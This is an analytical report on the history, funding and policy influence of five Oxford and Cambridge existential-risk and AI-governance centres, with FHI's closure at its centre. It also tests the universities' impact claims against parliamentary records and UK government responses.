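# Oxford and Cambridge Existential Risk Centres and Their Influence on UK Policy

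## The five centres: origins, money and the closure of the first

Since 2005, five research centres at Oxford and Cambridge have studied how humanity might destroy itself or permanently set itself back, and increasingly how advanced artificial intelligence might cause this. The first, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed inside FHI and left the university in 2021. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, founded in 2012) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI, founded in 2016). The fifth, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), is a research programme at Oxford. Both universities claim that this work changed public policy, most formally in the impact case studies that count towards their public research funding.

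An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its long-term potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. British policy papers tend to use a broader term, extreme risk, for rare events that could do harm on a national or global scale, existential risks included. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It first focused on poverty in poor countries, later took up longtermism, and has supplied much of this field's money and staff. AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and agreements under which AI is developed and used.

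Whitehall, the London street where several ministries stand, is the usual shorthand for the central government departments and their civil servants. Select committees belong to Parliament and are made up of MPs or peers, who take evidence from witnesses and publish recommendations. The government must respond to those recommendations but need not follow them, and a committee cannot change the law or direct a ministry. An academic can therefore give evidence to a committee without changing what a department does.

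### FHI from 2005 to its peak

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was writing about existential risks by 2001. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, planned to fund research on the future there, and he took his case to the university's development office. Martin gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of it funded FHI for three years.

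FHI's first grant came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, but the institute belonged administratively to the Faculty of Philosophy. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, writes in the institute's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the School expected its institutes to answer a "so what?" question about how their research could change the world, and that it supported policy outreach by those that could.

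The Future of Humanity Institute at first had three salaried researchers besides its director, and it took on work that brought in money. Its first major project, funded by the EU, was on the ethics of human enhancement. A book and a conference on global catastrophic risks followed in 2008 and covered AI as one of several topics.

FHI's turn to AI started with a book that Bostrom began writing in 2009. Its subject was existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke and an early manuscript of the book circulated. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. It warned that creating AI far more capable than people would probably be humanity's last great act, for good or ill.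 It became a bestseller, and Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, praised it in public. From Altman's praise, Ough (2025) infers in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the people now building advanced AI might have been less aware of its potential power if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

Money followed the book. Sandberg gives these figures:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
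|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, a US charity concerned with AI risk | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2m |
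| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

The Martin School, Amlin and the private donors gave FHI a little over £4 million in its first eleven years. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant alone was about three times that. Open Philanthropy is the grant-making organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and takes its approach from effective altruism. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Much of it stayed unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and, later, its refusal to allow any.

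Before that, FHI grew fast, adding a biosafety team, a two-year programme for young researchers and funding for doctoral students. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. Sandberg names eight of its people whom Parliament invited to present their work. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and the report he co-wrote, *Future Proof* (2021), date from the same outward-looking period. By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

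### The closure

In 2019, FHI staff listed threats to the institute, and many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze, one participant told Ough. In 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. FHI usually gave people contracts of two or three years, so it would shrink quickly if it could not replace those who left. GovAI, its largest team, left in 2021, and by June 2022 FHI's headcount was back at its 2017 level.

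Senior staff considered bringing in a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom continued to lead research. They also discussed joining one of the colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving Oxford altogether. None of this happened, partly because staff valued the tie to the university. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

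The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement attributed its closure to growing administrative obstacles within the faculty. Sandberg, more bluntly, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to move into an account FHI could use, even though the funder and the university had both already approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, described a more serious case to Ough. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world, but the expansion fell through because the university would have found the grant too hard to accept.

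Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, published by the student newspaper Cherwell, a university spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their contribution, but gave no reason. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with a few lines about regularly reviewing how best to organise research. The only specific reason on record comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

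Much of the criticism of FHI comes from its own people. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little into university politics to keep a stable relationship with its faculty, made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of Oxford, and stayed informal for longer than its size allowed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough collected are petty, such as travel without risk assessments and a guest's SIM card that nobody cancelled and the faculty kept paying for. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom reckons it set the institute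 back by about a year.

Other critics objected to the work. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of the research was poor and perhaps harmed the understanding of global risk. She also thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute who had to manage its political surroundings. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has called FHI's thinking a "noxious ideology". Neither offers evidence that the faculty acted for such reasons.

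These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A slow administration and an institute that neglected its administrators would produce the same quarrel, and former insiders describe both. Nobody outside the faculty can say how it weighed the two, since the chair who took over in 2018 declined to comment. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about the long-run future, was still running in the same faculty when FHI closed. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to recognise as philosophy. The faculty was therefore probably willing to house the subject, which suggests that FHI's size, habits and management led to its closure.

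A separate dispute concerned an email Bostrom had sent in 1996, aged 23, to a mailing list for people interested in radically improving human biology. In it he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he believed this, and used a racial slur. In January 2023 he learned that Torres was about to publish the email, and he published it first, with an apology. He repudiated the email but said the question of genetic differences between groups was outside his expertise. One former colleague called the apology insensitive, and Torres and others took the email and apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

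No published account links the email to the closure. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played a part and was told it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze began more than two years before the email came to light. However, the decision on contracts came only months after the investigation ended, so the dates alone do not rule out some effect on that last step.

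### GovAI leaves the university

FHI took up AI governance because its researchers concluded that a technical method for making AI safe would do little good unless someone made sure developers used it. According to Sandberg, Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on the subject. Oxford and the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* date the start to 2018, while GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes GovAI as "founded ten years ago", which would be about 2016. The dates may mark different stages in forming the same team.

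GovAI left Oxford in June 2021, during the freeze, to escape the faculty's restrictions. For a time it operated legally under Effective Ventures, which hosted several such projects. It is now a US non-profit with a British subsidiary, and in April 2026 it listed four directors: Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once administered FHI. It took on 11 new research scholars in 2025. Its known funding is older and comes largely from effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given it almost $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. By then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had added more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. GovAI has worked outside Oxford since 2021, which matters when the university counts its own effects on policy.

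### The Cambridge centres

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded CSER and launched it in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was still FHI's administrator when the planning began, became its first executive director. Sandberg calls the two centres siblings. CSER grew slowly, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. It studies biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

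The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's position in Cambridge has been uncertain recently. A $1 million grant described in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* helped to pay for a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. He left for Columbia University after about a year and a half. The centre's advertisement for his replacement, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), initially offered one year. A permanent post would depend on the success of a new master's course, and the director's duties included efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University". S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took the job in March 2025 and still held it in May 2026. In January 2025 the centre listed 18 full-time staff, a few of whom also worked for the wider institute it belongs to.

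That wider body is Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which dates from 2023 and also contains CFI and a third centre, on "human-inspired" AI. Its *People* page listed 53 names across the whole institute in May 2026.

CFI has the most conventional funding of the five centres, a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The Trust awarded it to Cambridge for a proposal developed with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was by then running CSER. He told the Future of Life Institute that the new centre would set CSER's concerns about high-level AI in a broader context, including responsible development and autonomous weapons. Oxford joined as a partner through the Martin School, alongside Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Sandberg counts CFI among the projects that tied FHI to AI engineering and policy, though Cambridge led it. The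 ten-year grant began in 2016 and ends in 2026, so the centre now needs other funding. Stephen Cave is its academic director. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh now runs a programme at CFI on the future of AI and responsibility for it. He has worked for three of the five bodies and sits on the board of a fourth. Because careers like his connect the centres, two of them giving a minister the same advice are not two independent sources.

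### AIGI and its relation to FHI

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) works on regulation, technical governance and international standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and trains graduates for posts in government and industry. Its *About* page names two leaders: Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist who now goes by Maike Osborne. In April 2026 AIGI listed about sixty people. Roughly ten held research or management posts, and most of the others were affiliates, doctoral students, visiting fellows and advisers. Its funders are harder to trace than those of the other four centres.

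AIGI has several ties to FHI. The Martin School, which hosts AIGI, provided about 60% of FHI's money up to 2016. Toby Ord, who was a senior philosopher at FHI for years, is a senior researcher at AIGI, and Dafoe is a visiting fellow. Sandberg lists Osborne among the FHI people who presented to Parliament. Trager also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*.

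AIGI is not FHI's successor. FHI named none when it closed, and AIGI has different leaders and a much narrower remit, which does not include pandemics, population ethics or the far future. Ord and some other former colleagues have regrouped at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no link to the university. Within four months of the closure, the Faculty of Philosophy had a Human-Centered AI Lab with entirely new staff. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI.

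## What the universities claimed, checked against the record

In 2021, a year after the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring, Oxford cited FHI as an example of what its philosophers had achieved outside the university. The example appeared in *AI*, an impact case study Oxford submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national exercise that grades university research and helps decide how much public money each university receives. Cambridge submitted a case study on CSER, *Existential Risk*, also under philosophy.

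### How an impact case study works

The university fills in a five-part form. It summarises the effect in about 100 words, describes the research behind it, lists up to six publications, describes the effect in full in up to 750 words, and names up to ten supporting sources. The sources can be public documents, such as committee reports, or testimonials the university has collected.

The university stands to gain from a good grade, and the form has no section for rival explanations or for advice that nobody took. The supporting sources also vary in strength. Cambridge claims "a significant influence" on a European Commission white paper on AI, but the source it lists is a copy of the advice CSER sent in, which proves only that CSER sent it. One of Oxford's testimonials comes from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Case studies are more useful where they give dates and paragraph numbers,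 because anyone can look those up.

Much of Oxford's case study concerns Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its effect on readers, companies and philanthropists. Its policy section makes three claims of influence, each on a recommendation by a group of British parliamentarians. Oxford names no decision by a minister or department that followed. Elsewhere it says FHI contributed to the emerging AI policies of institutions including the Bank of England, but the source it gives for the Bank is a seminar Bostrom held with its staff in April 2016.

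### The Commission on AI

Oxford's first policy claim is that Owen Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" a call by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for a standing Commission on AI. The committee took up the subject because the government, when asked, could not briefly set out the evidence behind its AI policy. It opened the inquiry in March 2016, received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

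The transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), dates Cotton-Barratt's appearance to 24 May 2016, while Oxford gives the date as 24 March. He told MPs that the average expert in surveys gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. He wanted more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and rules that would still work if the systems became far more capable.

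Cotton-Barratt did not ask for a commission. The MP Matt Warman said the government was about to set up a council for data science ethics, and asked whether AI needed one too. Cotton-Barratt replied that data science was probably the right level for the time being, and that the question might need another look in a few years. When Warman asked who should write the rules on patient data privacy, Cotton-Barratt said he did not know what process would work best.

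FHI, CSER and two allied organisations jointly suggested, in writing, a "Warnock-style" commission, named after the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) reports this in paragraph 65, eight paragraphs before the committee's own recommendation.

Others had asked for much the same thing. In a footnote, the committee noted that Future Advocacy, a think tank, had also proposed a Warnock-style body. Earlier on the day Cotton-Barratt spoke, Nick Jennings, a computer scientist on the Royal Society's machine learning working group, had recommended Warnock's commission as a model. In February 2016, before the inquiry opened, the innovation charity Nesta had published a plan for a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the former Royal Commission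 on Environmental Pollution.

The committee asked for a standing body at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to draw up principles for AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit "its progression". This was closer in form to Nesta's plan than to the one from FHI and CSER, since Warnock's inquiry was temporary and ended with a report, whereas the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution sat for about four decades. The body's proposed membership does resemble the "community of interest" that Cotton-Barratt had suggested in a separate written submission, which would bring AI researchers together with social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries. The phrase about limiting AI's progression also fits the centres' concerns, though the committee did not attribute it to any witness.

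The Turing Institute offered to lead the creation of the commission, Tech Monitor reported, and the committee's chair welcomed the offer. The government instead replied in January 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter, according to the committee's later report on algorithms (UK Parliament, May 2018). The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's intention to draw on expert advice. The two academies' own report, published in June 2017, set out principles for handling data but, in the committee's view, did not deal with algorithms more generally.

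In November 2017 the government announced a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. The centre came more directly from the committee's earlier report on big data than from its AI inquiry. That report had called for a Council of Data Ethics, which the government had agreed to create and which Warman mentioned to Cotton-Barratt. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) attributes the centre partly to a recommendation from the academies' working group. Oxford could have cited the centre as a delayed success, since it was close to what the committee had wanted, but neither explanation of its origin involves FHI.

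MPs heard evidence from FHI, cited it several times and recommended a Commission on AI, a version of an idea that FHI shared with at least three others. The government did not create the commission. Oxford also credited Cotton-Barratt's testimony, but the request for a commission was in the joint written submission, not the testimony. The Oxford Martin School (2016) had made a more modest claim when the committee's report came out, writing that its researchers "contributed evidence towards" it.

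### The Lords committee and the APPG on AI

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in June 2017. Bostrom testified to it that October, and FHI sent written evidence. Oxford claims two recommendations came "following" this evidence. One was that funding for PhD places in AI "be further expanded". The other was that universities and research councils should insist that applicants for AI grants show awareness of how their research might be misused.

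The word "following" shows only the order of events. Oxford's case study quotes both recommendations but nothing that Bostrom or FHI had asked for, so readers cannot compare the recommendations with what they had asked for.

The claim about PhD places is the weaker of the two. The word "further" implies that the expansion had already begun, and many universities and companies had an interest in more of it. In the summary of *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a PhD scheme partly funded by the private sector, along with a growth fund for small firms and more visas for skilled workers, to keep Britain among the best places to develop AI. That is an economic aim with no particular connection to FHI's work.

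FHI is a more plausible source for the recommendation on misuse. It helped run a workshop on the subject in 2017, and the resulting report came out two months before the Lords committee's own. The peers discussed FHI's main concern, machines far more intelligent than people, but concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They also thought it was too early for AI-specific regulation. They did call for a global summit to agree international norms for AI, but Oxford does not claim that FHI's evidence led to this call.

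In June 2018 the government responded to the call for better university education in AI by pointing to a new industrial master's programme, Computer Weekly reported. Two years later the business department wrote to the Lords about its progress on the committee's recommendations. The letter, BEIS (2020), describes the AI Sector Deal, a package of public and private investment, as the start of this work, followed by an advisory AI Council. But the government had announced the council five months before the Lords committee reported and launched the deal ten days after, so it must have planned both beforehand.

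Oxford's third claim concerns the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers with no official powers. The group cited Allan Dafoe's view that AI was both a national and an international issue. It then recommended looking at AI through "both a national and international lens" and mapping what other countries were doing. The similar wording suggests that Dafoe's remark helped shape the recommendation, though few experts would have disagreed with it. The group met in October 2017, but the university did not employ Dafoe until September 2018, according to its own staff list. Sandberg says Dafoe joined FHI in 2017, so he may have had some other tie to the institute by the time of the meeting.

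### The Future Generations group and bill

Cambridge's main claims about British policy concern things that CSER's researchers helped to set up. In 2018, Natalie Jones, a doctoral student affiliated with CSER, co-wrote a paper in the journal *Futures* recommending an APPG to represent people not yet born, who have no vote. CSER's researchers had supervised the work, and one of them, Adrian Currie, edited the special issue in which it appeared. The researchers then created the group with MPs and peers from several parties, and CSER hosted its secretariat for the first year.

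A coordinator of the group wrote in a testimonial for Cambridge that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research. The coordinator is not a neutral witness, but the testimonial matters little here because the same circle of people published the proposal, founded the group and provided its first office. Without them, the group would very probably not have appeared in that form.

The group's effect on policy is less clear, and Cambridge does not name a policy that the group's work changed. The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks. Four CSER researchers spoke at them, and one of the four, Simon Beard, wrote the report on the series. Much of the group's early work was therefore CSER presenting its own ideas to parliamentarians. The group also advised civil servants at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, came up in parliamentary debates,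 and opened an inquiry into long-termism in policymaking in late 2019.

The Future Generations Bill had a more prominent sponsor, John Bird, a member of the House of Lords who co-founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people. He became the APPG's co-chair in February 2019, and on 1 March he visited CSER to discuss the bill and the launch of its campaign, Today for Tomorrow. CSER's researchers advised on the drafting, and the bill included some recommendations from the *Futures* paper. According to Cambridge, Bird confirmed that without CSER's work his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist.

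Bird is the best person to say what prompted him, and the dates fit his account. But he co-chaired a group that CSER had helped to found, and there was already a precedent in Wales, which had passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, three years before the *Futures* paper. CSER may well have prompted Bird's bill and supplied some of its clauses, but a campaigner with his interests could have found the Welsh model without CSER. The bill had not become law by the time Parliament was dissolved in May 2024.

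### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of the 2017 workshop, which FHI and CSER organised together. It had 26 authors, including staff of OpenAI and of non-profit organisations. They examined how criminals, hostile states and others might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and political manipulation. One example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes an email tailored to a single victim. This takes a lot of human labour, but AI could automate it and make it possible on a much larger scale.

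"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers. It also urged researchers to consider possible misuse when choosing what to study and publish, and in some cases to assess the risks before publication. The Lords committee asked something similar of grant applicants two months later, and that similarity is the best reason to think the centres had some part in the committee's recommendation.

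The use of the report that Cambridge cites is much smaller. The Lords committee's report opens with an imaginary day in the near future, in which the reader receives a convincing fake email asking for bank details. A footnote to that scene cites *Malicious Use* for background facts on spear phishing. The Commons committee's 2018 report on algorithms also cites it for background facts, in a footnote to a passage on how widely machine learning might spread.

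Cambridge also says the report prompted a series of workshops on propaganda and information campaigns. CSER ran these with the Turing Institute and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The government's involvement would be better evidence of official interest than a footnote, but Cambridge lists no source for the claim that the report led to the workshops.

In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results. Cambridge's boldest claim is that the company did so "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". But OpenAI's own staff had helped write the report that made the recommendation.

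Both universities used the report in their case studies. Oxford lists it among FHI's research, while Cambridge calls it "CSER's research output" and acknowledges FHI as co-author. Both can fairly claim a joint work, but anyone adding up the two centres' achievements should count it once.

### The claims ranked

The table runs from the best supported claim to the least. It judges how well the evidence supports each claim, whatever the claim's importance.

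| Claim | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| The Lords committee cited *Malicious Use* | The footnote is there for anyone to check. |
| CSER brought about the APPG for Future Generations | CSER's circle published the idea, helped to found the group and housed it. |
| FHI informed the Commons committee's call for a Commission on AI | The committee cited FHI's proposal, but others had made similar ones and Oxford credits the wrong evidence. |
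| The Future Generations Bill would not exist without CSER | The sponsor confirms it, but he was a close ally and Wales already had such a law. |
| Dafoe influenced the APPG on AI | The group cited him and used similar words, but the point was commonplace. |
| FHI lay behind the Lords committee's recommendation on misuse | The subject and timing fit, but Oxford shows only that the recommendation came after FHI's evidence. |
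| FHI lay behind the Lords committee's call for more PhD places | The expansion had already begun, and the committee's reasons were economic. |

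## What the centres proposed and what government did

Universities choose which successes to put in an impact case study, so a way to look for influence without relying on that choice is to compare a dated proposal with later government policy and see whether they share wording or design. A match alone doesn't establish influence, because other people may have proposed the same thing, or events may have pushed ministers towards it anyway.

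In early 2021 Toby Ord, then at FHI, proposed an AI Risk Unit in the business department and specified its tasks, staff and budget. This detail makes it unusually easy to check whether the government created the unit.

### Early routes into government

In 2014 Mark Walport, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, made innovation and risk the subject of his annual report. Ord and his FHI colleague Nick Beckstead contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies, but no department had to respond to it.

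The pandemic made the centres' case more urgent. The government compiles a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. In 2020 researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute explained to a parliamentary inquiry how that estimate could have been so wrong. Officials had assessed risks only two years ahead, left out anything rarer than a 1-in-100,000-year event, and estimated likelihoods largely from past events, especially recent ones such as SARS and Ebola.

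The researchers, who had interviewed current and former officials, recommended an independent chief risk officer, a post common in finance. The officer would assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the plans.

### Ord's AI Risk Unit

In October 2020 the House of Lords set up a temporary committee on how the government assesses and plans for risks. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord gave the committee a plan based on a structure common in industry, where business units manage their own risks, a central office checks the units, and independent auditors check both.

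For the first line, Ord wanted eight units of two to six civil servants each across the ministries. A Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, with an office of 11 people, would hold them to account. Outside government, a National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13 would audit the system and give advice.

The AI Risk Unit would have a head and two other officials, one to deal with the new central office and one with the rest of the department. It would cost about £260,000 a year. Its work would include AI safety research, tracking progress in AI and bringing technical experts into government. The whole plan would cost £8.26 million a year, split about equally between staff and the adviser's first projects.

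Ord based his case for the money on his book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. The largest single risk was AI, at one in ten. He called these "rough personal estimates". His argument depends heavily on them, although someone who thought the true figure was a hundred times lower might still find £8 million cheap.

He also told the committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. This made the plan easier to carry out, but it also meant that the people proposing the bodies already had candidates and donors for them. Ord submitted the plan alone, but it was partly the joint work of the two centres. Experts at FHI and CSER had prepared the costed projects, and an annex came from a paper by two CSER affiliates.

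### What *Future Proof* kept

In June 2021 the plan reappeared in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that takes academic work on extreme risks to officials. Ord was a lead author with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran CLTR and were also CSER affiliates. Three FHI researchers contributed to the chapter on biosecurity. The contributors on AI were Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung of OpenAI, who sat on CLTR's board.

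The Deputy National Security Adviser had now become a Chief Risk Officer, as in the evidence of 2020. The eight units survived only in general form, with the number in a footnote, and the one example was a unit for the electricity grid. The AI Risk Unit had gone, but its tasks remained as separate recommendations:

- £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, through a new body or an existing one;
- £1.5 million a year for a scheme to place AI experts in Parliament and the civil service;
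- £35 million a year for computing power, free of charge, for AI safety research and other socially useful work.

Ord and colleagues also wanted the government to keep AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear weapons, and to persuade other countries to do the same. Ideas similar to some of these soon appeared in official documents.

### Ministers take notice

The government's clearest acknowledgement of the centres came in July 2021, when the Cabinet Office asked for views on a national resilience strategy. Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible, wrote that the government should keep up with research from bodies such as the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity", by which she can only have meant the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

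The National AI Strategy followed on 22 September. In it the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that is about as capable as people but has goals that conflict with theirs. The government had not affirmed this before, according to *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brief signed by Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

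The government committed the Office for AI, a small unit, to assessing long-term AI safety, including the state of technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. It also promised to monitor AI progress more closely. Each commitment corresponds to a recommendation made in *Future Proof* three months earlier, but leaves out the sums of money that the report proposed.

This is the closest match of the period, but it does not prove that officials took the commitments from *Future Proof*. A national strategy takes many months to write, so much of the text may have existed by June. Talk of alignment was also common by then at London-based DeepMind and at OpenAI.

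On the same day Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, quoted Ord at the United Nations, borrowing an image from *The Precipice* of humanity as a teenager just old enough to get into serious trouble. But Johnson used it to call for action on climate change, which was already his policy. Ord thinks climate change is a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

### The Lords committee and its members

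Martin Rees, CSER's co-founder, helped bring about the Lords committee that received Ord's plan. Its chair, James Arbuthnot, later told the House of Lords that Rees had suggested a special committee after seeing how badly prepared Britain was for Covid-19. Rees became one of the committee's 12 members, as did Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and David Triesman, both visiting researchers at CSER. All three declared their ties to the centre.

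The committee took oral evidence from 85 people, including Simon Beard of CSER, Stephen Cave of CFI, and Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of FHI. *Future Proof* came out in June 2021, during the hearings, with endorsements from Rees and Browne. The invitation to CSER's staff is therefore weak evidence that people without ties to the centre wanted to hear from them.

In December 2021, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer to head a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would set standards and audit the government's preparations. The report did not include the departmental units Ord had proposed, including the AI Risk Unit.

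*Future Proof* placed the Chief Risk Officer inside government and gave the auditing to a separate institute. The committee instead gave both jobs to one arm's-length office. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer wrote afterwards that a clear distinction between the two was "fundamental".

In the passage leading up to this recommendation, the peers cited several witnesses but not Ord. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, wanted an independent body with statutory powers, and the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter wanted a prominent person or body to scrutinise the government. Letwin had endorsed *Future Proof*, but he had already written his own book on national resilience.

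Others called for a chief risk officer too. The Commons Public Accounts Committee wanted one, according to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) mentions "several calls" for the post. The centres had asked for one early, in 2020, but the role was already standard in finance, and the pandemic made it an obvious suggestion.

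It is also hard to tell how far the centres influenced the committee's criticism of the risk assessment's two-year horizon. The peers wanted the assessment to look five years ahead, and 15 years for slow-moving or unlikely risks. CSER and FHI had criticised the short horizon in 2020, but the committee also heard the criticism from Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser.

The peers cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) on smaller points. They used Beard's advice that work on possible futures should be transparent and open to challenge, and they quoted Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, who wrote CSER's evidence, on the need for international agreements. CSER said only that the larger recommendations had "featured in recent reports" by the centres and other scholars.

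### The government's answer

The government replied in March 2022. It accepted many of the committee's recommendations, promised to consider others and rejected two, which Arbuthnot later described as "not central themes". It postponed a decision on the Chief Risk Officer and the new office until other reviews had finished.

Senior officials disliked the idea of a risk officer. At a Public Accounts Committee hearing, Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, warned that the post could blur accountability and encourage department heads to shift responsibility to someone else. Another official, Chris Wormald, doubted that one person could do the job.

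The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) says that officials had already identified many of the improvements through their own reviews and a National Audit Office report. For the risk assessment, they had also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering and consulted several hundred people. This work, rather than the centres' influence, may explain why the government accepted the recommendations that it did.

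George Robertson, another former Defence Secretary on the committee, did not accept this account. In a Lords debate in January 2023, he recalled that neither the ministers nor the officials who gave evidence had shown much urgency about these problems. Both sides had an interest in claiming credit. The minister who answered the debate called the committee's report "influential", which supports Robertson, but she was praising the peers, not the centres.

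By then the government had published a resilience framework and appointed a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office. The minister said the government had chosen not to establish a new body. Browne passed on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)'s request for an international forum on resilience. CLTR called the framework "a promising step" but wanted more.

The table compares the centres' main proposals with the government's position in January 2023.

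| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Unit in the business department | Not created, though the Office for AI received some similar tasks |
| Chief Risk Officer | Changed to a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office |
| Independent institute for extreme risks | Not created |
| Risk assessment that looks well beyond two years | Partly accepted, with the main focus on the next five years |
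| Closer tracking of AI and more technical expertise | Accepted as aims in the National AI Strategy |
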